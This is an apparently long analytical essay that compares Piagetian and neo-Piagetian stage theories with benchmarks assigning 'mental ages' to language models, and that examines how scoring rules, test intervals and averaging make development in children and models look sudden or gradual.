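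Flavell thought that Brainerd had confused the causes of a stage with its effects. Being in a stage could explain a child's answers even if nobody knew how the child had reached it. Tracy Kendler added that if a boy's answers to one task put him in the second of three stages, psychologists can predict how he will do on other tasks and which stage he will enter next. These predictions could fail, so the stage label is not circular.

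Kendler's argument largely answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the theory depend on those predictions being right. Kurt Fischer, who was working on a rival theory, thought they often weren't. He accepted that Piaget's theory offered explanations but thought some of them were false. Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton described evidence that could have supported Piaget. If individual children advanced on many different tasks at the same age, that would be a convincing sign that some common process had changed.

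In another reply four years later, Perret-Clermont (1982), in *Continuing commentary*, reported that children's thinking changed most when they had to solve a problem with someone who saw it differently. As Brainerd had asked, researchers can vary this cause without changing the test. It may explain why a child makes progress, but not why many abilities should progress together. Brainerd warned in response that researchers who can describe a task in abstract algebra shouldn't assume that people who solve it have that algebra in their heads. This mistake is also easy to make with language models.

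### Uneven mastery

Studies of children gave little support to the prediction that related abilities appear together. When someone rolls a ball of clay into a sausage, its amount, weight and volume all stay the same because no clay was added or removed. Yet children usually accept this first for amount, then for weight, and last for volume, at about 12 in the traditional tests. Piaget knew of such gaps and called them horizontal décalages, or lags within a stage. Lags can occur even within one ability. Marcel Kinsbourne reported that children could conserve number with three objects before five, and with five before seven, and that they succeeded earlier with sweets than with tokens.

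Some of these gaps may come from the tests. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who worked with Piaget in Geneva, cited a 1975 study in which children conserved one form of volume at about eight, the same age as weight. Simplified tasks can lower the age at which children succeed, as the naughty teddy did for number. But Ellen Markman argued that when children pass one conservation task years before another, a defender of the theory can always call the gap a décalage, because nobody had given a rule for telling a décalage from a failed prediction.

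Other researchers defended the idea of a shared organisation by showing that children's scores on different tasks were correlated. Such correlations are weak evidence, because any two things that grow with age will be correlated in a group of mixed ages. Among 60 children aged two to seven, Fischer's group found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skills and shoe size. To find out whether two abilities are connected apart from age, researchers have to compare children of the same age or follow the same children over time.

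Factor analysis is a more systematic way to study such correlations, because it estimates how many dimensions are needed to explain them. Researchers who applied it to parent-reported milestones found three dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that children progress on everything together. The result is not a direct test of Piaget's theory, however, because factor analysis describes how children differ from one another, whereas a stage describes how each child changes.

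### Several strategies at once

A child may think about even a single task in several ways. In *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler studied how children in the first years of school add small numbers. Earlier researchers had concluded from average solution times that children of this age count up from the larger number. When Siegler asked the children after each problem how they had solved it, they reported using this method on only about a third of the problems. On the rest, they said they remembered the answer, counted from one, broke the problem into easier ones or guessed. Most children used several of these methods.

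Siegler later described development as overlapping waves. Children use several strategies over the same long period, and mainly change how often they use each one as they get older. On this view, a stage label names at best the child's most common strategy. The same could be true of a language model, which may solve the same problem differently when the wording changes, and its average score would not show this.

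The neo-Piagetians tried to keep the idea of stages while accepting that mastery is uneven. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that the number of things children can keep in mind at once grows by about one every two years between the ages of 3 and 15. This capacity limits which problems a child can solve, but the child's experience and the details of the task also matter. Fischer likewise thought that children have an upper limit at each age, which may differ between areas of skill.

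Mental capacity has an advantage over equilibration as an explanation because researchers can measure it with a separate memory test and then predict which problems a child will solve. It can therefore meet Brainerd's third requirement. But neo-Piagetian stages are more modest than Piaget's, since they describe only the most a child can manage under good conditions and not how the child thinks about everything.

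### Piaget's stages in *CogLM*

*CogLM*, the benchmark that put GPT-4 at the level of 20-year-olds, has 1,220 multiple-choice questions covering ten abilities, each assigned to one of Piaget's stages. *CogLM* tested 207 people aged 6 to 20 on ten questions per ability and kept the results of the 141 who took at least ten minutes. It also tested models from Meta's OPT and Llama 2 families and OpenAI's GPT series. The table shows some of the scores, adjusted so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The number after each ability is its stage.

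| | Hidden objects (1) | Simple facts (1) | Conservation (3) | Induction (3) | Deduction (4) | Planning (4) | Assigned age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | −4 | 64 | 14 | 11 | −1 | 14 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 32 | 79 | 0 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 97 | 66 | 64 | 28 | 7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 97 | 90 | 79 | 99 | 59 | 20.0 |
| Adults | 100 | 98 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 21.5 |

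Average scores mostly fell from earlier stages to later ones, which the researchers considered consistent with human development. But scores for abilities within the same stage varied more than the theory allows. GPT-4 was almost perfect at deduction but much weaker at planning, although both belong to the fourth stage. It was also better at deduction than at any third-stage ability. OPT 6.7B could answer simple factual questions but did no better than chance when asked whether hidden objects still exist.

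Question length may account for part of the overall decline. Depending on the ability tested, questions for the first stage average 11 to 19 tokens, and those for the fourth average 30 to 78. It is also doubtful whether the questions test the abilities Piaget had in mind. One question for the sensorimotor stage asks what colour snow is, which a baby could not answer. Infants show they know about hidden objects by searching for them, whereas a language model has to read a sentence about a ball under a cloth.

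### How the ages are calculated

To turn scores into ages, the researchers fitted an equation to 80% of the human questionnaires. The weights and ages they report imply roughly this formula:

age = 3.7 + 2.6*s*₁ + 6.7*s*₂ + 3.6*s*₃ + 6.4*s*₄

Here *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the average scores for the four stages, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. The formula produces an age for any combination of scores, including combinations that Piaget's theory rules out.

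| Hypothetical test-taker | Age from the formula |
|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 4 |
| Perfect in the first two stages, guesses in the last two | 13 |
| Guesses in the first two stages, perfect in the last two | 14 |
| Guesses in the first stage, perfect in the other three | 20 |

In Piaget's theory, children build each stage out of the one before, so nobody should have the abilities of the last two stages without those of the first two. Yet the formula assigns a slightly higher age to a test-taker with only the later abilities than to one with only the earlier ones. A model with none of the abilities of a two-year-old could get the same age as GPT-4. The formula lets strengths in one stage make up for failures in another, which contradicts Piaget's theory.

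The human data do not justify the ages assigned to the models. Total scores had a correlation of 0.74 with age, which is lower than Fischer's figure for shoe size. For the remaining 20% of questionnaires, or about 28 people, the rankings by predicted and real age matched closely (a correlation of 0.94). This shows that older children and teenagers did better on the test, as they would on many school exams, but it does not show that they passed through stages. Nobody younger than six took part, so the ages of 4.8 and 5.2 given to the two smallest OPT models are extrapolations.

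### Does the stage explain the score?

*CogLM* also tests whether later abilities depend on earlier ones. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that it lacked one ability and tested it on the others. When told it lacked an early ability, the model scored lower on later ones and on the GSM8K maths problems. The researchers concluded that the model's abilities depend on one another much as human abilities do.

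They changed only the prompt and did not remove an ability, so the result is not the kind of separate evidence that Brainerd wanted. To try to remove knowledge of hidden objects, for example, they asked the model to imagine being a child under two and mentioned Piaget's theory by name. A model that plays a toddler well should also fail at maths, whatever its abilities depend on. The result may show only that GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on text about toddlers and could imitate one.

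The researchers named post-training as a key influence alongside size, but the evidence for this is weak too. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model an age of 7.3 and its chat version 10.3. But they scored the base models by the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers and had the chat models write out their answers, so the two versions differed in test format as well as training. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the article describes the chat version as far better at every stage, but its detailed results list identical scores for the two.

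### Models that fail at the early abilities

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoreCognition, a benchmark for models that take in images as well as text. Its 1,503 questions cover 12 abilities that children acquire at different ages. The earliest include knowing that hidden objects still exist, and the later ones include understanding people's intentions and how mechanical devices work.

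The researchers tested more than 200 models and found nearly the reverse of the pattern in *CogLM*. Models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones, and larger models had little or no advantage on the early ones. The difference between the two benchmarks is probably largely due to format. A model can learn from text that a ball under a cloth is still there without being able to track a hidden ball through a series of pictures.

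To check whether correct answers reflected understanding, the researchers altered some questions so that the scene looked much the same but the right answer changed. Ullman made similar changes to false-belief stories. The researchers concluded that larger models relied more on shortcuts and came no closer to real understanding.

These scores don't form stages either. A model that succeeds at the later abilities without the earlier ones has not built the later ones on the earlier ones, at least not in the way Piaget described. However, the questions about early abilities may depend more on fine visual detail, so models could fail some of them because of poor vision. Li, Gao and colleagues also rely less on the theory than *CogLM* does. They used research on children to choose which abilities to test, and a benchmark built this way can be useful even if models have no stages.

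### Rating the maturity of a model's writing

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) uses a different theory, by the psychologist Robert Kegan. It describes five stages in how people make sense of themselves and others, which continue into adulthood. People in stage 2 are guided by their own needs, those in stage 3 by relationships and approval, and those in stage 4 by values they have worked out for themselves. In stage 5, which is rare, people can weigh several systems of values against one another.

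The researchers asked 29 models to complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...". Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each model's set of answers three times. It put GPT-3.5 Turbo in stage 2 and most current leading models in stage 4 or between stages 4 and 5. Newer models tended to get higher ratings. Release date and model type (leading, or small and fast) together accounted for about 70% of the variation in ratings.

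No people rated these answers, and it is uncertain how well an AI rater measures Kegan's stages. When the researchers gave the same test to 83 people, three human raters gave the same rating for only 23 of them. An AI rating matched the human raters' consensus exactly in 46% of cases and came within half a stage in 83%. This is accurate enough to detect a large difference between groups of models if the rater applies the same standard to all of them, but Gemini may rate answers higher when they resemble its own.

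Since each model received one stage for all 20 answers, the ratings cannot show whether its answers fit together as a stage requires. Another part of the study suggests the rating does not measure a limit on the model's thinking. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 23 people at stages from 2 to 5 and had it complete the sentences as each of them. Three AI models, including Gemini, identified the intended stage every time. Gemini could therefore write like someone at any of these stages when asked, whereas people, according to Kegan's theory, can't simply choose to think at a higher stage.

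Xiao and colleagues say that their ratings describe text, and they do not claim that models have human stages. The ratings rise with release date, which shows a change in how models write by default. But this rise comes from comparing successive versions, so it does not show any one model maturing. A plausible explanation is that developers increasingly train models to give balanced answers that consider several points of view, and such answers score higher on this scale.

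### Why an equal score is not a mental age

A psychologist can use a child's mental age to make reasonable guesses about what else the child can do, because children have similar brains and bodies and learn many of the same things in a similar order. A language model shares little of this background, so the same score supports far fewer guesses. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, for example, received a mental age of 10.3 but did no better than chance on questions about conservation, which most ten-year-olds would find easy.

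The same model can also score at very different age levels on different tests. GPT-4 performed at about the level of six-year-olds on Kosinski's strict false-belief tasks and at the level of 20-year-olds on *CogLM*. These figures can both be accurate as comparisons of scores, and they conflict only if GPT-4 has one underlying mental age that both tests measure.

Even children with equal scores can think in different ways. Karmiloff-Smith described seven-year-olds whom researchers had taught to balance a beam by multiplying each weight by its distance from the pivot. They did as well as twelve-year-olds, even when the pivot was off-centre. The experimenter then asked both groups to add two more weights to the off-centre beam they had just balanced. The seven-year-olds, unlike the twelve-year-olds, put equal weights on the two ends, which would tip the beam. They had learned the procedure without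 understanding why it worked. A model trained on thousands of similar problems might also learn a procedure without understanding it.

Children can also have a high mental age without reasoning at the matching Piagetian stage. Herman Epstein cited a 1974 study by Webb of children aged 6 to 11 with IQs of about 160, whose mental ages ranged from about 10 to 18. None of them showed formal operations until they were nearly 11. Epstein took this as support for stages tied to biological age. Whether or not he was right, the results show that inferring a child's stage from a test score is risky, and inferring a language model's stage that way would be even riskier.

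### What stage terms can still do

A stage label can be a useful summary if it gives readers more information than an average score would. Researchers could test this by assigning each model a stage from its results on half the tasks, then using that stage to predict its results on the other half. If the stage predicts them no better than the model's average score does, the label adds nothing. None of the three studies of models reports such a test.

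They also compared finished models, so they could not show whether abilities from the same stage appear together during training. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who found that scores on four benchmarks began to rise at about the same prediction loss. Researchers can measure loss without using the benchmarks, so this finding comes nearer to Brainerd's standard than a stage label does. But four sets of exam questions and maths problems cover far too narrow a range to show a new organisation of thought.

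Stage theories may be most useful for finding where models differ from children. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 41 on induction, which includes finding the formula behind a sequence of numbers, and 0 on conservation, which includes a question about the total mass of a stone cut in two. A child seems unlikely to have that combination of scores. The model may have scored this way because formulas are common in text, while people rarely write down that a broken stone still weighs the same.

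A finished model that matches ten-year-olds on every task may still have acquired its abilities in a completely different order. But if even a single test of the finished model shows a combination of abilities that no child ever has, the model cannot have developed in the human order throughout, as long as its low scores reflect missing abilities and not trouble with the questions.

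## Sudden or gradual growth: the effects of scoring and test intervals

Many claims about emergent abilities require sudden change, although a stage theory does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes performance on many tasks as changing sharply with model size and during training. It treats this as a safety problem because developers who cannot predict sharp changes may not predict a dangerous ability. But how sharp a change looks depends on how researchers score the answers and how often they test, as well as on the child or model.

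### Steep, abrupt and discontinuous change

A rise is steep if the score goes up a lot over a short stretch of age, training or model size. It is abrupt if most of the change falls within a small part of the range measured. Both are matters of degree and depend on the axis. If a child learns to walk in three weeks, the change looks abrupt on a chart of the first ten years but gradual on a chart of one month.

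Calling a score discontinuous is a stronger claim. It means that the score jumps from one value to another without passing through the values in between. In symbols, a score *f* jumps at time *t* if the difference *f*(*t* + *h*) − *f*(*t* − *h*) does not shrink to zero as *h* does.

No finite number of tests can prove or rule out a discontinuous jump in a model's score. Suppose a model scores 20% at one checkpoint and 80% at the next. A vertical jump fits both scores, but so does a straight line. Testing a checkpoint halfway between them might show that the whole rise happened in the second half, but a jump and a line would both still fit that half. Further tests can narrow the gap to a single training step at most, since the model has no state between steps. Tests can show that the score rose by 60 points within a certain number of tokens, which sets a minimum for its fastest rate of growth.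 It is more useful to ask whether a rise is steeper than ordinary gradual learning would produce.

### Many gradual improvements, one steep rise

Frank argued in *Nothing in childhood makes sense* (2019), a post on the blog Babies Learning Language, that everything children do is a skill, which improves gradually with practice and maturation. Complex skills require several simpler ones. To pass a false-belief task, for example, a child has to follow the story, remember where the object was, understand the question and hold back the obvious answer. If these components succeed or fail independently, the chance of passing is the product of their individual chances of success.

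| Success at each step | Three steps, all right | Ten steps, all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If a task requires ten independent steps, improving the success rate at each step from 0.5 to 0.8 raises success at the whole task by only 11 percentage points. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 56 points. A psychologist who tested only the whole task would see a long period of failure followed by rapid success, even if every step had improved steadily.

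If a task has *n* steps and a model's success rate at each is *p*, its overall success rate is *p*ⁿ, which rises *np*ⁿ⁻¹ times as fast as *p*. For a ten-step task, overall success rises about a fiftieth as fast as *p* when *p* is 0.5 and about nine times as fast when *p* is 0.99.

The assumption of independence is an approximation. A tired child may fail at several steps at once, and if failures tend to come together, the whole task is easier than the product suggests and the rise is less steep. Still, the calculation gives researchers a baseline for judging a steep rise. Frank argued that psychologists who claim a sudden change should show that it is faster than continuous growth in the component skills would predict, not just that older children do better than younger ones.

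Frank also thought that common research habits make development look more sudden than it is. A statement such as "babies can pick out words from speech by seven months" may mean only that the average of a group of seven-month-olds differed significantly from chance. With a larger group, the researchers might have found the same ability in six-month-olds.

### The same argument about language models

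The abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent in 2022 included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Scores on all of these stayed near the floor until models reached roughly the same size. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and 175 billion for sums with four or five digits. This difference would follow from Frank's argument, since a longer sum has more digits to get right, although each digit may also be harder to get right in a longer sum.

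Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the scoring. They assumed that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*, following the power law (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability of getting a token right is then e raised to the power of minus the loss. If an answer has *k* tokens, and the model has to get every one right,

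accuracy = [e^(−(*N*/*c*)^α)]^*k*

This is Frank's product with tokens in place of skills, so the last column of the table also applies to an answer of ten tokens. As an alternative, they counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If the model gets each of *k* tokens right with probability *p*, the expected count is about *k*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises.

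"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth.

They also found that the smaller models' accuracy had been above zero all along. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When they used many more questions, every model they tested scored above chance.

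Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold, even though the model doesn't have to get a chain of tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score *z* grows gradually with a model's size *s*, for instance as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the benchmark measures only whether *z* is above a fixed value. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 32% gets the question wrong. If the next model reverses these figures, it gets the question right, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

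More than 92% of the emergent abilities annotated on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. That count alone doesn't show that the scoring rules matter, because most tasks might use them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps they had selected disappeared. They also made an ability seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by changing the scoring. The networks improved smoothly with size when scored on one handwritten digit at a time, but seemed to acquire a new ability when they had to get a whole set right.

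### What the scoring argument leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated their objection, having measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved across small models even while accuracy stayed flat. They thought this did not fully explain the later rise in accuracy, partly because it did not let them predict when the rise would come.

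Wei later replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. This reply is correct about usefulness. If a model used to finish one ten-step task in a thousand and now finishes nine in ten, it has become useful for those tasks, and a developer assessing dangerous abilities should take the change just as seriously. A steep rise on a task people care about is real, whatever its cause, but the scoring argument undermines the further conclusion that something inside the model changed suddenly.

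Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height may increase steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that people often do not know how to divide a real task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so they cannot use gradual progress on those parts to predict the sharp rise.

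Wei also pointed out that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. On the phonetic task, even the loss had a marked kink, and several scores that gave partial credit rose at the same model size. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Both accuracy and the probability of the correct choice, a graded score, stayed flat until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2.

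The Brier score, by contrast, was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues replied that it can improve without any progress on the task. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the right answer a probability of 25% and one wrong answer 75%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it learns only to spread that 75% evenly over the three wrong answers, the score improves to 0.75, but the right answer still gets 25%. A smooth curve can therefore reflect progress at something other than the ability in question. These exam scores have a definite onset but climb gradually after it, so they are a case of emergence without an abrupt change.

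Single training runs provide better evidence of abrupt change. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the one correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because they recorded this probability directly, the jump could not come from multiplying the probabilities of several tokens or from applying a pass mark. When they copied certain attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the gain. This suggests that the model changed internally in the same short interval.

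Even probability can make steady improvement look sudden. If the loss on the right token falls steadily from 8 to 4 to 1, its probability rises from 0.03% to 2% to 37%, which looks like a late leap. Plotting the loss as well would show how much of the leap comes from converting loss to probability. Scoring is only one complication. Some apparent emergence disappeared when models received equal fine-tuning, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models could fall into two separate clusters even under a graded score.

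### The vocabulary spurt

Psychologists had a similar dispute about how toddlers learn words. In the classic account, children learn words slowly until they know about 50, at around 18 months, and then suddenly speed up. Several theories attributed this "vocabulary spurt" to a major change in the child's thinking or grasp of language.

In 2004, Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent examined whether individual children had a spurt in word learning. They fitted two curves to each child's rate of learning. The logistic curve is S-shaped and would indicate a change from a slow stage to a fast one. The quadratic curve can rise faster and faster but has no such transition. As Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) note in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, the quadratic curve fitted better for most children. Most children learned faster as they got older, but their records gave no reason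 to divide this acceleration into two stages.

Bob McMurray argued in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007) that even the acceleration in children's word learning does not require a change in the learner. It will occur if children learn many words in parallel and the vocabulary contains more difficult words than easy ones. For example, it would occur if a child heard every word in a small vocabulary once a day, learned each after a fixed number of hearings, and more of the words needed many hearings than few.

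| Hearings needed | Number of such words | Total known by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 30 |
| 300 | 40 | 70 |
| 400 | 80 | 150 |

The child learns eight times as many words in the last 100 days as in the first 100, although the child's method, memory and daily experience do not change. The acceleration comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard words. A model that learns gradually could show the same pattern on a benchmark with few easy questions and many hard ones.

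McMurray's argument shows that no change in the learner is needed, but it doesn't rule one out, and children do get better at processing speech during these years. Frank, Marchman and colleagues, in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined 26 datasets from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to six years. In each experiment, children saw two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and heard a sentence naming one of them. The researchers measured how much of the next few seconds the children spent looking at the right picture, and how quickly they turned to it if they had been looking at the wrong one.

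Children's accuracy in recognising words rose roughly with the logarithm of age, so they gained about as much between one and two years as between two and four. They also became faster and more consistent, with no sign of a sudden transition. Children who recognised words faster overall tended to have faster-growing vocabularies. However, a child's improvement in recognition was not specifically linked to that child's vocabulary growth, so the study does not show that faster recognition drives the acceleration in vocabulary growth. Most of the children came from cross-sectional data, and a smooth curve across many children may not describe how each child develops.

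Age curves from pooled studies can also mislead. In *Estimating age‐related change in infants' linguistic and cognitive development*, Cao, Lewis and colleagues (2025) combined published results on 25 phenomena in early language and thought. They expected effects to grow with age, but most did not change meaningfully. They checked several explanations, including whether researchers give older infants different versions of the tests, and none accounted for most of the flat results. The flat curves do not show that infants fail to develop in these respects. The researchers stress the need to measure children of different ages in the same way, because otherwise neither flat nor steep curves are easy to interpret.

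### How gaps between tests create false steps

Adolph and colleagues studied how testing less often affects a record of development. They asked the parents of 11 infants to note every day which of 32 motor skills, such as crawling or standing alone for three seconds, they had seen their child perform. Eight of the infants had parents who were academics or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology. Another family gave up after three months because the task was too gruelling. The final data contained 261 records, each following one skill in one infant.

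Only 16% of the records showed a single change from never performing the skill to performing it every day. In the other 84%, infants switched between success and failure about 13 times on average and up to 72 times. For example, one infant stood every day after first standing, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

The researchers then deleted days from the records to simulate testing at intervals of 2 to 31 days, assuming that nothing had changed since the last test. They tried every possible starting day for each interval.

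| Interval | Variable records that looked like a single step | Average error in age of onset |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | none | 4.3 days |
| Weekly | 51% | 6.3 days |
| Monthly | 91% | 15.1 days |

When the interval between records reached about two weeks, the infant who had switched 21 times looked the same as the one who had switched once. Most of the loss of sensitivity came with the first few days of widening. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) reports that going from daily records to records every second day reduced sensitivity to these changes from 100% to 57%.

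To calculate the age of onset, Adolph and colleagues needed a rule for skills that come and go. They gave each day an activity level

*A*ₜ = *E*ₜ + 0.8*A*ₜ₋₁

where *E*ₜ is 1 if the infant performed the skill that day and 0 if not. An infant who performs the skill every day approaches a level of 5. The skill counted as stable once the level passed 75% of that, or 3.75, which takes seven successful days in a row when starting from zero. The onset was then the point where that climb had begun.

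They also shuffled the days within each fortnight to create more records, so the table shows an error of 4.3 days even for daily testing. Only the increase above that is due to wider intervals. At 30-day intervals, 59% of estimates were too late, and the worst estimate of all was off by 109 days.

Parents' mistakes probably do not explain the variability. A parent who had seen an infant stand on Monday would be more likely to record standing on Tuesday when it did not happen than to miss it when it did, and this would hide changes. Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants learning a skill work close to the limit of their ability, so they pass the criterion on good days and miss it on bad ones. If so, scoring a gradual improvement in balance as pass or fail makes standing seem to come and go for a time, and infrequent testing makes it seem to appear all at once.

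### How gaps between tests hide real spurts

Infrequent measurement makes sudden growth in children's height look gradual. Standard growth charts show a smooth curve, with faster growth in infancy and adolescence. Michelle Lampl and colleagues measured infants every day and found that they grew in bursts. Adolph and colleagues report that an infant could gain as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day, after days or weeks of no growth.

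Weekly measurements still showed the bursts, but they seemed fewer and larger, with longer pauses between them. Measurements every three months or every year showed only the smooth curve of the charts. More frequent measurement also helped to explain the bursts. In a later study, Lampl's group implanted sensors in the legs of lambs and recorded bone length about every three minutes. Around 90% of the growth took place while the lambs were lying down, although they spent only slightly more than half their time lying down.

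### Why the two kinds of score err in opposite directions

If an infant fails a pass/fail test on the first of one month and passes it on the first of the next, the record shows a single change. In between, the infant may have switched between failing and passing three, five or 21 times. Leaving out tests can remove changes from the record but never add any, so longer intervals between tests tend to make pass/fail records show a single step.

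A graded score, such as height, can take many values, and researchers usually join the measurements with a line. If the score rises by *J* over an interval *D*, the line's slope is *J*/*D*. The true curve must be at least that steep somewhere in the interval, and it may be far steeper. If all the growth happened in one burst, doubling *D* halves the line's slope even though the burst was just as fast. Wider intervals therefore tend to make growth in graded scores look more gradual.

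Benchmark scores often combine the two kinds. Each question is pass/fail, but the percentage correct is graded. If a model learns and then forgets the answers to individual questions between two checkpoints, the graph will not show those changes or any brief rise or dip in the percentage. A large difference between two neighbouring points may still be a gradual change. Somewhere between them, the curve must be at least as steep as the line joining them, but that line can have a low slope if the interval is wide.

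### A jump between two checkpoints

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each through training. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. In trained models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call these heads attention sinks. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, attention sinks went from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu describes as a sharp transition. Xu describes their spread in the Pythia model of the same size as a gradual ramp.

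The checkpoints in this comparison are far apart and unevenly spaced. The table shows the OLMo jump and one stretch of the Pythia ramp, using Xu's counts of heads in each layer.

| | OLMo 1B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen at the two checkpoints | 117 and 264 billion | 6.3 and 21 billion |
| Share of heads that are sinks | 7%, then 70% | 11%, then 30% |
| Average rise per billion tokens | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
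| Average rise per doubling of tokens | 54 points | 11 points |

OLMo's rise is about five times as steep as Pythia's on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of training the same width, but only a third as steep per token. OLMo's "sharp" transition may have taken up to 147 billion tokens, about half as many as Pythia's entire training used.

The scoring could also have made the growth look more sudden. Xu counted a head as a sink once its attention to the first token was at least 30 times its attention elsewhere. If many heads had climbed slowly from 20 times to 40 times over the same period, the count would have risen sharply as they passed 30. To find out, a researcher could plot the ratios themselves and test more checkpoints. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), OLMo's developers released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.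 If that holds for this version, 69 untested checkpoints lie between the two in the table.

### Choosing checkpoints

Sometimes no checkpoint is available between a low score and a high one. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in two small Pythia models. The measure of this behaviour rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, the next public checkpoint. At Pythia's roughly two million tokens per step, the gap covers about a billion tokens. The checkpoints cannot show whether the rise was spread across that gap or took only a few steps.

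A change can also be over before the first checkpoint. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* studies heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. According to previous work, these heads form after between 64 million and 3 billion tokens of training, but the first OLMo checkpoint that the study considered came after 4 billion. The researchers therefore used Pythia, which has earlier checkpoints, to follow up experiments on small models of their own. For each small model, they had saved 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens, the earliest after 250,000.

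*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar problem with Pythia, whose checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show the same kind of heads forming in detail. The study retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. This is practical for a tiny model but very expensive for a large one.

Adolph and Robinson advise researchers who study children to start with widely spaced tests, find the period in which the change occurs, and then test densely there. Researchers who study language models can do this after training has ended, if someone saved the checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues searched Pythia's 154 checkpoints by repeatedly halving the range in which a model first succeeded, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. They dated the onset to the midpoint between the last failure and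 the first success. Where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps, or about a billion tokens.

The search works only if a model that has succeeded continues to succeed. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this was true of their tasks. For the infant who alternated between standing and not standing, with 21 switches in all, the same search could have settled on any of the 11 days when the infant switched to standing. Before using the search on a new ability, researchers should test several consecutive checkpoints around the apparent onset. Outsiders usually cannot do this with commercial models, because releases are much further apart and developers rarely publish the checkpoints in between.

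## Single runs and averages across runs

Frequent tests can show how one learner changes. But psychologists often average results across many learners, which can make sudden changes look smooth. Researchers who compare model sizes usually have only one model of each size, so a smooth change across sizes can look sudden.

### How an average hides jumps

Suppose ten children take the same test every week for ten weeks. Each child scores 0 until a certain week and 100 from then on, and a different child makes this jump each week. In a second group of ten, every child gains 10 points a week.

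| Week | Children who jump | Children who improve steadily | Average of either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two at 100, eight at 0 | All at 20 | 20 |
| 5 | Five at 100, five at 0 | All at 50 | 50 |
| 8 | Eight at 100, two at 0 | All at 80 | 80 |

The two averages are identical. In the first group, the average is just the percentage of children who have already jumped, so its slope depends on how spread out the jumps are, not on how fast any child changed. The psychologist William Estes gave the classic warning about this in 1956. As Smith and Ell (2015) summarise it in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve, so the average generally can't reveal the form of individual learning. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 article on animal learning, traces similar worries back to the 1930s and argues that averaging has hidden how quickly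 many animals go from novice to expert.

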